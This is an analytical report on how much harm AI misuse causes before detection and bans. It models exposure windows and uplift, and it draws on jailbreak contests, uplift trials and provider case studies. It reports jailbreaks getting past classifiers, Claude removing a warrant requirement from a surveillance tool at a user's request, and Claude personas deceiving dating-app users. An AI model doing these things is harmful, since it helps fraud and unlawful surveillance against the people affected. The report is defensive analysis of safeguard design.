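# How much harm AI misuse does before detection and enforcement stop it

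## What happens between a misuser's first harmful request and the ban?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI model to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company, which makes the Claude models, broke up between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including computer intrusion, fraud, surveillance and attempts at biological misuse. Most people use the strongest models as an online service, so the company that runs the service (the provider) can refuse a request, watch how an account behaves and close it. Some harmful requests get past these defences, and the misuser keeps getting answers until the provider notices and acts. How much harm that allows depends on a few quantities, most of them lengths of time, which are easiest to explain with an invented case.

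### An invented case, hour by hour

Suppose someone with little programming experience wants software that will break into the networks of small companies. They open an account at nine in the evening. The model refuses their plain requests, so they use a jailbreak they found on a forum. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a model's safeguards and draw out answers that the model would normally refuse to give. This one works about one time in three, so when the attacker leaves a script running that sends thirty requests an hour, about ten of them get a useful reply.

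| Hour | Event | Useful answers so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The model gives its first harmful answer | 1 |
| 5 | An automated check flags the account, which joins a queue | about 50 |
| 14 | A human reviewer opens the file | about 140 |
| 16 | The reviewer concludes that this is misuse | about 160 |
| 20 | A senior colleague approves a ban | about 200 |
| 24 | The ban takes effect on every account the attacker holds | about 240 |

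The flag at hour 5 comes from a classifier, a model that only sorts text into categories, here harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers running at once, each detecting one type of violation. In the invented case, the classifier raises a flag only after a run of suspicious exchanges. That happens at two in the morning, so no one reviews the file until the day shift.

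Real providers describe a similar sequence. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools flag an account or a conversation, and trained staff then read it in context and decide whether it breaks the rules, needs a closer look or needs no further action. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access "immediately". That promise applies only to the last rows of the table and does not shorten the first sixteen hours. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models to businesses, uses an AI reviewer first and calls in staff when the automated review is not confident enough. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, the customer then gets an email and, unless the abuse is severe or recurring, usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. This is fair to an honest business with one bad user, but it could give that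 user extra days to continue.

Providers have a reason to check carefully before banning a user, because some bans are mistaken. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* records 52,000 appeals from banned users in the second half of 2025, of which the company granted 1,700, or about 3 per cent. That is not the error rate for all bans, because many banned users never appeal.

Three symbols describe the timeline. Detection time, D, runs from the first harmful answer until the provider recognises the misuse, which here takes 16 hours. Enforcement time, R, runs from that moment until a block, ban or patch takes effect, another 8 hours. Their sum is the exposure window:

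W = D + R = 16 + 8 = 24 hours.

R is also called the "detection-to-enforcement window", a name that can mislead because R covers only the second part of the exposure. A provider that bans every misuser within eight hours of detection may still have served this one for sixteen hours beforehand. The split between D and R also depends partly on which event the provider counts as detection. If it counted the flag at hour 5, D would fall to 5 hours and R would rise to 19, but the attacker would have just as many answers. Anyone comparing two providers' response times should therefore ask for W, or at least ask when each provider starts measuring R.

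### What each response stops

A ban is only one way a provider can respond to misuse, and it comes late. The earliest response is a refusal, in which the model declines to help. A refusal stops only one request, so the attacker can reword it and try again, as the script in the invented case does twenty times an hour. But the provider can use repeated refusals as a warning signal.

A system separate from the model can block an answer even when a jailbreak has got past the model's own training. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads the prompt and then reads the answer in small batches while the model is still writing it. A first check that uses little compute screens all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a stronger check that uses more. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sometimes holds back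 an entire answer while it runs an extra check, and the user sees none of the answer if it fails. If an account has recently sent many risky requests, OpenAI may also run such checks for a while on everything the account sends, including requests on harmless subjects. In all these cases the attacker keeps the account, but fewer requests succeed.

A warning does not by itself stop misuse. OpenAI tells users that a warning does not mean it has suspended or closed their account, only that it may do so if violations continue. A warning can alert a company that a customer is misusing its product, but a determined attacker also learns from it that the provider has noticed. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* ties warnings for business customers to thresholds of bad behaviour across the whole account, so a warning may arrive well after the first harmful answer. For high-risk requests to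 GPT-5, OpenAI's procedure is to return an error and send a warning email, then cut off the organisation if the requests continue past a stated time, usually seven days. A misuser who got ten useful answers an hour would have 1,680 after seven days. A notice period that long is tolerable only if something else, such as real-time blocking, keeps the number of useful answers close to zero in the meantime.

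Suspension closes an account temporarily. Because the provider can reverse it, it can be justified by weaker evidence than a ban would need, and it stops the user from getting more answers while reviewers investigate. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says the company may limit access during a review when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. OpenAI admits that this sometimes affects legitimate security researchers. If a business does not tell OpenAI which of its users sent which request, OpenAI may suspend the whole business. If it does, OpenAI may suspend only the user responsible, which is more precise but slower because human review and warnings come first.

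A ban closes the account for good, but it stops the person only to the extent that the provider can identify their other accounts. This is why OpenAI says it may also ban a user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. Stolen access makes misusers harder to identify. In one intrusion Anthropic investigated, an attacker stole a victim's API key (the code that lets a program use the model at the owner's expense) and used it to run further attacks for roughly three weeks, with the activity appearing under the victim's name.

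The last response, a patch, changes the model or its classifiers so that a particular jailbreak stops working for everyone. A patch alone leaves the attacker with an account and a reason to look for another jailbreak. In the invented case, the ban ends the first attacker's exposure window at hour 24 but leaves the jailbreak on the forum. For anyone else who copied it, the window stays open until the provider patches the jailbreak or catches them separately.

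### How many answers fit into the window

Whether 24 hours is too long depends on what the attacker needs. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from using the model. An answer the attacker could have found in five minutes with a search engine provides very little uplift. Anthropic uses the term in nearly this sense, for how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have caused without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of an operation.

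Let k be the number of harmful requests that the model must answer before the attacker has meaningful uplift. Only requests that serve the attacker's aim and get a useful reply count towards it. Let q be the request rate, the number of such requests answered per hour over all the attacker's accounts. The script in the example sends thirty an hour, but q is 10, because refusals do not count. With a universal jailbreak, one that works for nearly any harmful request, q would be close to 30 with no extra effort on the attacker's part. At a steady rate the uplift time, the time the attacker needs, is

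U = k/q,

and the number of requests answered before enforcement is

N = qW.

The attacker reaches uplift if N is at least k, which is the same as saying that W is at least U.

If an attacker needs k = 100 answers and gets ten an hour, U is 10 hours. In a 24-hour window they collect N = 10 × 24 = 240 answers, more than twice what they need, but in a 6-hour window they collect 60, which is 40 too few.

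In the table's 24-hour case, the attacker passed 100 answers at hour 10, four hours before anyone opened the file and before any of the enforcement time began. If the provider had banned the account as soon as the reviewer reached a conclusion, R would have been zero and W would have been 16 hours, but the attacker would still have left with 160 answers. A faster ban therefore could not have prevented the uplift. Earlier recognition could have, and so could suspending the account based on the flag alone. If the provider treats the flag at hour 5 as detection and suspends the account within an hour, D is 5, R is 1 and W is 6 hours, as in the second calculation.

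Even a ban after six hours may not stop the attacker, who keeps the 60 answers and needs only 40 more. If they can open a new account, that takes four hours. If the second account also lasts six hours, the total reaches 120. For this reason Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, count a ban as time added to the attacker's work, not as the end of the attempt. The formula N = qW covers one uninterrupted run. If the attacker comes back, the answers from every run add up, and the provider has to keep that total below k.

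The model also simplifies by treating every answer as equally valuable and uplift as all-or-nothing, though somebody with 60 useful answers out of 100 has presumably gained something. It takes W as known in advance, but detection comes at a random moment, so the model should estimate the probability that it comes too late. Still, the comparison of W with U matters most, and in real cases an attacker can finish well before detection. One intruder in the Anthropic investigations went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours, about half the length of even the six-hour window.

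### Why a safety case needs these numbers

A provider that wants to show its service is safe enough may write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, say a safety case consists of a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument that links the two.

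In the invented case, the claim might be that no attacker of this kind gets 100 useful answers before the provider cuts them off. The evidence would be an estimate of k from specialists in the type of harm, a measurement of q from people the provider pays to attack its safeguards, and a record of W from past incidents or drills. The argument is that qW < k. A provider that relied on real-time blocking alone would mostly have to show that q is very small, but one that relies on bans or patches concedes that some harmful answers get out and has to show that they are too few to matter. It can't show this just by saying that it bans misusers promptly, because whether six hours is prompt enough depends on k and q. If the specialists can say only that k lies between 50 and 200, a six-hour window, which lets out 60 answers, fails at the lower end of that range, and the provider must shorten the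 window, cut the rate or weaken the claim. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the general form of this reasoning, in which testers estimate how much the safeguards slow attackers down and a risk model converts that delay into an estimate of harm.

The numbers also go out of date. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers' safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a model, while safety engineers keep theirs up to date from the first design until the system goes out of use. Buhl and colleagues foresee, for example, an incident team finding a jailbreak on social media and returning to the safety case to check whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. Suppose the new prompt, together with a faster script, raises q from 10 to 50. Uplift time drops from ten hours to two, and a misuser can now get 300 answers in a six-hour window.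 An argument that was sound a week earlier no longer holds, even though the provider responds as quickly as before.

For some harms, no realistic response would be fast enough. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests can cause significant harm, or when the harm comes faster than the developer can respond. With k = 3 and q = 10, the attacker needs eighteen minutes, but the reviewer in the invented case did not open the file for fourteen hours.

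## How many requests and how much time does an attacker need?

The example assumed that the attacker needed 100 useful answers, an arbitrary number. A real estimate of k has to come from specialists who work out how an attack would go, experiments that give only some participants access to a model, or records of what misusers did. Most of the published evidence concerns biology, where AI companies fear some of the gravest harms. Even there, researchers usually record how well people did and how many hours they had, but seldom how many requests they made.

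### What Anthropic assumed

A threat model describes who might attack, what steps they would take and where they would need help. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) summarises the company's threat model for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic developed it after consulting the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity group SecureBio and an expert workshop. It considers attackers with a basic background in science or engineering. Anthropic expects them to need "dozens of queries" over weeks if not months, because the project would take that long and because the company thinks repeated advice along the way would help far more than one short session.

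Sixty useful answers over six weeks is about one every 17 hours, which is slower than any model responds. An attacker with all sixty questions ready could ask them in an afternoon, so the long U depends on the assumption that new questions keep arising as the work goes on. Anthropic admits that this may be wrong, because a novice might quickly get a good plan from the model and then carry it out alone over the following months. The company had no confident view of how likely this was, provisionally left such cases out of its main analysis, and conceded that its protection against them was weaker. It keeps the details of its threat models internal, so outsiders cannot check how the experts arrived at "dozens".

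### What novices managed in trials

An uplift trial compares how well people with a model and a control group with only the internet do the same task. On computer-based tasks, the benefit appears within hours. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight collections of test questions, with time limits from 90 minutes to 13 hours. Access to mid-2025 models raised accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times is a ratio of odds. On a 90-minute test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without them. Experts without models scored 22.2 per cent, though they had at most half an hour per question.

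Every 30 minutes the participants also entered their best guess so far, which gives a rough curve of uplift against time. On most of the test sets, the model users' scores kept rising while the control group's hardly moved. But on the longest task, people with models did no better than people without. Zhang and colleagues suspect the models had little to add because they had given the participants the key published paper on the subject. If they are right, uplift depends partly on what an attacker has already found elsewhere.

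An appendix to Anthropic's 2025 report describes a preliminary trial with written plans. Twenty-four people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours, spread over two or three days, to write a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search. Another eight had a model without safeguards, and their plans scored significantly higher. The last eight had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak to it. They did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day. So 16 hours with an unrestricted model was enough for uplift on a written plan, whereas the same report's threat model assumes that meaningful uplift takes weeks or months. These are consistent only if a better plan does not by itself count as meaningful uplift.

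Most people with less background and less time made almost no progress. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 20 people without scientific training had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus. Ten used the company's own model, Beam, and ten used a rival, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, which suggests that five hours were too few for most such people. But one Kimi user scored 56, about 85 per cent of that group's total, and a provider worried about rare, capable misusers should care more about that person than about the median. The trial cannot support Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model gives novices material uplift, because it had no comparison group that used only the internet.

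Even eight weeks with AI models made little measurable difference to novices' success in a physical laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of the time, with the safety classifiers disabled. The participants worked without guidance through 39 four-hour sessions on safe tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. Four participants with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, too few to rule out a real effect. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Model users also tended to get further through the procedures, and they succeeded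 at growing cells about six days sooner.

Hong and colleagues found that model users sent an average of 23 prompts a day. That is about 850 each over the 37 sessions that a typical participant attended, many times the "dozens" in Anthropic's threat model. Yet using a model did not significantly improve completion of the core tasks. Heavier users also did not do significantly better at growing cells, the only task on which enough people succeeded to test this, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect. If each answer added a little uplift, heavier users should have done better. The researchers suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

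Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot of the same kind at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). Employees with no laboratory experience attempted a standard exercise with bacteria, some with a reasoning model and others with only the internet. The researchers recorded which parts they completed.

The four trials with results above differ in almost everything that could affect k:

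| Task | Participants | Time allowed | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology problems on a computer | 57 | 1.5 to 13 hours per task | Logged, with results plotted against time |
| Written plan, people with science or engineering backgrounds | 24 | Up to 16 hours | No count given |
| Written plan, people without scientific training | 20 | 5 hours | No count given |
| Laboratory work | 153 | 156 hours over 8 weeks | 23 prompts a day on average |

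### Requests sent and requests usefully answered

The 850 prompts are requests sent, and k counts only requests usefully answered. Suppose an attacker sends s requests an hour and a share p of them get a useful reply. Then

q = p × s, and U = k/(p × s).

At the laboratory trial's pace of 23 prompts in four hours, a person sends a little under six prompts an hour. If k is 100 and every reply is useful, uplift takes about 17 hours. If only one reply in three is useful, it takes about 52 hours.

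Safeguards can push p far lower. In 2025 Anthropic ran a public contest in which people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons past an early version of its classifiers. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average, or roughly six hours per useful answer. Much of this time went into finding a method, but even people who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the eighth. A grader also told them how good each answer was, which is feedback a real attacker would lack. On the sixth question they needed at least 40 rounds of it.

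A jailbroken answer may still be a poor one. Anthropic scored the detail in the contestants' winning answers and in an unguarded model's answers to the same eight questions. The jailbroken answers totalled 38.7 points and the unguarded ones 56.0, so the contestants got about 69 per cent of the detail, partly because they moved on as soon as an answer passed. If an answer's value were proportional to its detail, an attacker would need about 145 jailbroken answers to match 100 unguarded ones.

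Even that overstates how useful some jailbreaks are. In the 24-person trial, the jailbreak produced replies about virology, but the people who used it wrote plans no better than those of people with a search engine. Counting only useful answers, p may have been close to zero even though the model answered freely. Each group had only eight people, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic also warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade answers as much.

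In real cases of misuse, too, attackers send more requests than they get answered. In May 2026, according to Anthropic, its classifier blocked every exchange in which a Claude user sought help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous. But the request came through a platform that served many virologists, and the platform's developers built a mechanism that passed sensitive prompts to a competitor's model. An attacker can therefore be closer to k than any one provider's logs suggest. Anthropic also blocked many, but not all, of the requests from a group in northern Yemen that was writing guidance software for missiles. The group got enough answers to keep working and test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. A provider that reports only the share of requests it blocks leaves out how many it answered, which is the number that matters.

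### Weeks with a weak model, an hour with a strong one

The people in Anthropic's biological case studies are working scientists, unlike the novices in trials. One of them, a researcher outside the United States, spent several weeks planning experiments on bird flu and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two weak ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. The models helped with the scientific literature, study design, data analysis and editing. Anthropic judged the uplift limited and mainly clerical.

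The other case involved a reseller, which passed many customers' requests through one account. One customer used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application for research on pox viruses in about an hour. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design, statistical plan and contingency plans. The classifiers did not block the work, which was dual-use (usable for both good and harm) and explicitly aimed at weakening the virus.

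The two researchers' tasks differed, and writing a funding application for virus research is far from making a virus, so comparing the cases can't show that k has fallen a hundredfold. Anthropic does not claim that either researcher intended harm, and it gives no message count for the one-hour draft and no separate estimate of its uplift. The reseller's account exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days, but more than a dozen unrelated customers shared it, so the total doesn't show how many messages any one of them needed. The cases do show that message counts can be badly misleading, since the first researcher got mostly clerical help from thousands of messages, while the second got a full research proposal in an hour. A provider that assumed U was always a matter of weeks would have been wrong about the second researcher.

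### Why k falls

Attackers need fewer requests when models are better. In the laboratory trial, the mid-2025 models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so participants wasted prompts. A model that gets such details right the first time, or returns a whole plan instead of a fragment, lowers k even if the attacker stays the same. Anthropic says its evaluations clearly placed its 2025 models well below the level needed to meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but it can no longer give that assurance for its current models. Of the four trials in the table, only Reflection AI's used models from 2026, so the others may already overstate k.

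Users' skill should matter too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Zhang and colleagues found indirect support for this. On a test of laboratory technique, the best model working alone scored 49.2 per cent, while novices using models scored 25.3 per cent. The models could have helped more, but the novices failed to get that help or did not trust it. Someone who learned to use the models better would need fewer requests for the same result.

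The direct evidence is weaker. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier experience with biology or language models changed how much the models helped people grow cells. But nearly everyone in their trial was a beginner, so it could not show how much the models would help a trained biologist.

Agents make the biggest difference to how many requests and how much time an attacker needs. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, using software tools and correcting its own mistakes, so one instruction can replace a long conversation. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three biological tasks that also require programming, such as writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Every agent beat the median human expert on all three. In a physical test, a robot correctly assembled DNA by following scripts written by an OpenAI model.

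Reflection AI later ran 13 models on one of these tasks, which involves designing DNA fragments, and allowed each attempt up to 800 messages and two and a half hours. Three of the models succeeded every time. A person using such an agent would type one instruction, so k is 1 if it counts instructions. It could be several hundred if it counts messages, but the agent gets through them within the two and a half hours, at up to 320 an hour if it uses its whole allowance. U shrinks either way. A provider could go wrong by mixing the two units, for example by estimating k from a novice's chat messages and then comparing it with a count of an agent's instructions. An attacker who had given an agent three instructions would then appear to be far below a threshold of 100.

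### Expert judgement fills the gap

Few researchers report uplift as a function of requests. Zhang and colleagues logged participants' queries and collected a guess every half hour, so they have much of the data needed to do so, but they published uplift only as a function of time. A trial designed to find k would limit different groups to, say, 10, 50 and 250 useful answers and look for the number at which their results began to exceed those of an internet-only group. Such a trial would be expensive. Hong and colleagues needed about 150 people for just two groups, and because so few finished the core tasks, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Trials with computer-based tasks are cheaper, but the same generation of models that helped people greatly with those tasks helped them much less with laboratory work, so a value of k from one setting may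 not hold in the other.

For now, most values of k are expert judgement, and the laboratory trial offers one check on how good that judgement is. Before the results were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27 per cent of the people with models would complete the core tasks, against 12 per cent of those without. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent. The forecasters greatly overestimated what novices could do, and they expected a large benefit from the models that the trial did not detect. Experts can also underestimate novices, as the trial's planners did when estimating how many people would manage to grow cells without a model.

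Any estimate of k should therefore be a wide range, tied to a particular harm, kind of user, model and unit of counting. If the low end is two dozen useful answers, the lowest reading of Anthropic's "dozens", and the rough high end is the laboratory trial's 850 prompts, the high end is about 35 times the low end. At ten useful answers an hour, U would be between about two and a half hours and three and a half days. The invented provider's 24-hour exposure window would be about ten times too long in the first case and easily short enough in the second.

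## Which harms can a late ban still prevent?

Comparing W with U treats harm as something that happens all at once, when the attacker gets the last answer they need. But someone who uses a model to chat with fraud victims does harm from the first day and adds to it every day after. Let H(t) be the accumulated harm t hours after the first harmful answer, including harm that nobody can now avert. A provider that halves its exposure window saves

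H(W) − H(W/2),

and how much that is depends on the shape of H.

### Three harm curves

Sometimes one answer does all the harm, for instance when an attacker is missing only one detail. H then reaches its full value at the first answer, so H(W/2) equals H(W). Halving the window prevents none of the harm, whether from 24 hours to 12 or from two minutes to one. The provider can prevent this harm only by stopping the answer before the attacker receives it.

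If harm builds up steadily, at h per hour, then H(t) = ht and halving the window W prevents hW/2, which is half the total. Banning a fraudster one hour sooner prevents the same amount of harm whether the provider usually takes a day or a month.

The third curve is the one in the invented case, where the attacker has nothing useful until they have k answers, and harm then jumps by J at time U. Halving the window from W to W/2 prevents all of J if U lies between W/2 and W, and otherwise prevents none of it. If U is 10 hours, cutting the window from 24 hours to 12 prevents nothing, while cutting it from 12 to 6 prevents all the harm, provided the attacker does not come back.

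A provider seldom knows U, so it must use the expected saving from halving W, which is J × P(W/2 < U ≤ W). Suppose that U lies in the earlier range of 2.4 to 85 hours and is equally likely to fall within any doubling in that range, such as 5 to 10 hours or 10 to 20. Halving W from 24 hours to 12 then has about a 19 per cent chance of preventing the harm, as does halving it from 12 to 6. Halving W from 200 hours to 100 has no chance, because even the slowest attacker finishes within 85 hours.

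### A day of delay in the dating-app fraud

The clearest published example of steady harm is a China-based studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as having only human members. About three-quarters of the profiles a user saw were Claude personas. Users had a chat allowance and bought coins to refill it. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 personas sending about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people.

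Averaged over 14 days, that is about 1,800 people (74 an hour) and 169,000 messages a day. At that rate, cutting a 24-hour window to 12 hours would spare about 900 people.

The average doesn't show how long people stayed. If everyone left within a day, each day of delay in the ban would bring in 1,800 new people. If the same 25,000 people chatted every day, another day would bring in nobody new, but each person would get about seven more messages from a machine posing as an admirer and might buy more coins. Anthropic's totals fit either pattern.

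The average also gives the same weight to a person who lost interest after three messages and one who confided in a persona for two weeks. In a few of the chats that Anthropic sampled, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and the persona stayed in character. A count of people also doesn't measure the money they lost. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic gave no figures for victims' ages or losses and did not say whether anyone had complained to the police. FBI figures in KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* put losses from all American romance scams at nearly $1 billion last year, with people over 60 losing more than half of it. Victims sometimes recover part of their money, for example when a bank reverses a card payment, so harm already done may shrink later.

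The formula hW/2 also assumes that the ban ends the fraud. This studio bought its access through resellers that rotated accounts, and it already used other companies' models for smaller jobs, so it might have replaced Claude. Anthropic therefore passed its findings to the other AI companies and to Apple and Google. In a separate case, the operator of the platform for virus researchers regained access within days of a ban in May 2026.

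Suppose a banned fraudster needs g days to get back in, and the provider takes W days to catch them each time. The fraud then runs for W/(W + g) of the time. If g is three days, the fraud runs 82 per cent of the time when detection takes two weeks, 25 per cent when it takes one day and 14 per cent when it takes half a day. Faster detection still reduces the time the fraud runs, but only if the provider keeps finding the same operator.

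### When most of the harm comes early

Some harms, such as those from a social media post, happen mostly at the start. In *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content*, Schneider and Rizoiu (2023) modelled how much harm a platform prevents by deleting harmful posts within 24 hours, the deadline they understood the European Union's Digital Services Act to set.

In their model, each harmful post directly prompts b further harmful posts on average, and each of those can prompt more. Because b is below 1, the chain dies out after an average of 1/(1 − b) posts, counting the first. If the platform deletes every harmful post a fixed time after it appears, each one prompts a smaller number, c, and the share of harm prevented is

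1 − (1 − b)/(1 − c).

The speed of the chain depends on the content's half-life, the time a post takes to prompt half of its direct successors. Schneider and Rizoiu estimated the half-life and b, the average number of direct successors per post, from tweets under two hashtags in the second half of 2022. The median b was 0.75 for #climatescam and 0.44 for #americafirst, and the median half-lives were 7.5 and 14 minutes. If it stays up, a harmful #climatescam post leads to a chain of four posts. Deleting it after 24 hours, or nearly 200 half-lives, still lowers b to about 0.65 and the chain to about 2.8 posts, which prevents 29 per cent of the harm. This is because, in the model, about 14 per cent of a post's direct successors appear after the first day, and each would have started a chain of its own.

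The 24-hour figures below are Schneider and Rizoiu's, and the others come from putting shorter times into their equations.

| Platform deletes each post after | Harm prevented, #climatescam | Harm prevented, #americafirst |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 29% | 13% |
| 12 hours | 33% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 23% |
| 10 minutes | 58% | 30% |

Halving the delay from 24 hours to 12 prevents another four percentage points of the harm for one hashtag and two for the other, whereas it would halve the harm from a fraud that does damage at a steady rate. The hashtag figures come from a model in which Schneider and Rizoiu assumed that harmful and harmless posts on a topic spread in the same way. Nobody checked whether the individual tweets were harmful.

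Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective*, simulated a network of about 10,000 users and also found that the early hours matter most. Removing illegal posts within nine hours on average cut their spread by 95 to 100 per cent. Removing them after an average of one day cut the number of people who saw them by only about 60 per cent, and removal after more than 46 days made no difference. The 60 per cent is not comparable with the 29 per cent, because the first refers to people reached and the second to posts.

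Truong and colleagues also dispute the earlier study's premise, pointing out that the Digital Services Act sets no explicit deadline and requires only timely action. Any deadline would start when someone notifies the platform, and by then most of the delay is over. Platforms report a median of less than 24 hours from notification to action. But Truong and colleagues fitted curves to the platforms' own 2024 records and estimated that the time from posting until half of the illegal content was gone ranged from 4 days on TikTok to 198 on YouTube. The curves fit the records only roughly, but the poor fit can't explain such a large gap. In this report's terms, R was under a day and D was days or months, so a stricter limit on R would have achieved little.

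Comparing the response time with the half-life of the harm is also useful for AI misuse. A fraud that would have done damage at a steady rate for a year takes six months to do half of it. A ban that ends the fraud after 24 hours therefore prevents more than 99 per cent of the harm, compared with between 13 and 29 per cent for a tweet removed after the same time.

These percentages don't apply to AI account bans. Deleting a post removes the harmful content and can interrupt its spread, but a banned attacker keeps every answer the model has already given and can open a new account. If the answers are private, there is also no spread for a ban to interrupt. A jailbreak posted on a forum is more like a harmful post, since people copy it and pass it on, but banning the person who posted it does not take it down.

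An AI provider may see propaganda made with its model much earlier than the social network where it is posted does. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles. According to Anthropic, most of the articles it found drew little visible response before it removed the account. The ban therefore came after Claude had written thousands of articles but before they had influenced many people. Providers don't have this extra time when an operation already has an audience. In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking user supplied Claude's output to a radio station that was already broadcasting every day.

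### What outlasts the ban

A late ban can still stop continuing harm, which lasts only while the attacker keeps using the model, but it cannot undo irrecoverable harm. Most real operations cause both. Banning the studio stops its personas from chatting but does not return anyone's money.

A ban cannot recover stolen data, but the sooner it comes, the more organisations it can protect from the rest of the campaign. In one case Anthropic investigated, a criminal crew collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. If the crew worked at an even pace, it would already have had about 70 per cent of the tokens when banned after 24 hours, or about 35 per cent when banned after 12.

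Victims can recover part of the loss by cancelling stolen tokens, although attackers in these cases also created new credentials so they would keep access if the tokens were cancelled. Exposure of a person's political history cannot be undone. A lone French-speaking hacktivist combined stolen records with older leaks in a search engine and published it through anonymous dark-web services, where anyone could look up people linked to a political movement by name. Closing the hacktivist's access to Claude does not take those services offline. Similarly, once someone has copied a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a ban does not remove those abilities from the copy.

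Finished software can keep doing new harm without the model that wrote it. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build Lakana 360, a surveillance system for the state intelligence service that covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. The system runs on the intelligence service's premises with local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped further design work but did not stop the surveillance.

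The harm curve for such a tool is flat while the developer builds it, then climbs steadily for as long as anyone uses it. A ban one day before completion might prevent years of harm if the developer cannot finish the work with another model, but once the tool is complete, a ban prevents only improvements and repairs. To prevent the harm from a surveillance tool's use, W therefore has to be shorter than the time it takes to build the tool, which may be weeks.

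### Knowledge that still needs work

A ban can't take back answers an attacker already has, but it can still prevent harm because the attacker may still need help turning them into a working weapon. Within hours of their apparently failed rocket test, the missile builders in Yemen returned to Claude to find out what had gone wrong. A ban at that point would have denied them that help, though they would have kept the offline simulation toolkit they had also built. In the laboratory trial, too, few novices with access to models finished the core tasks.

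The time this work takes gives other people a chance to step in. Let L be the time from uplift to physical harm, and A the time that police or other authorities need to act once the provider has recognised the misuse. They can still prevent the harm if

D + A < U + L.

Suppose an attacker gets all the answers they need in 10 hours, then faces three months of laboratory work. A provider that recognises the misuse after two weeks is far too late to withhold the answers, but it can still give the authorities about eleven weeks' warning. R does not appear in the formula because the warning matters here, not the ban.

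Anthropic makes a similar argument about biology. It expects that spotting worrying research early will give a "window of opportunity" for policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. The bird-flu project it found was still at a very early stage. But that researcher had signed up with an anonymous email address and connected through rented servers in the United States, and police can't intervene if the provider can't identify the person. The authorities must also be willing to act, which is doubtful when a state supports the research. Anthropic told governments about the platform for virus researchers in May 2026, and the chikungunya work it had been worried about continued to advance.

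### How slow is tolerable

A late ban is most useful against frauds and propaganda campaigns that need the model every day. Even after a week, it prevents most of the harm a long-running operation would have done, provided the operator doesn't come back. The harm done in that week, at the dating apps' average rate, affects about 12,500 people. A late ban can also stop a weapons project that still has months of physical work ahead, but only if detection comes early and someone acts on it. For a software project, the ban has to come before the tool works. For data theft, it has to come within hours at most to protect any one victim. If a single answer is enough to cause the harm, any ban after that answer is too late.

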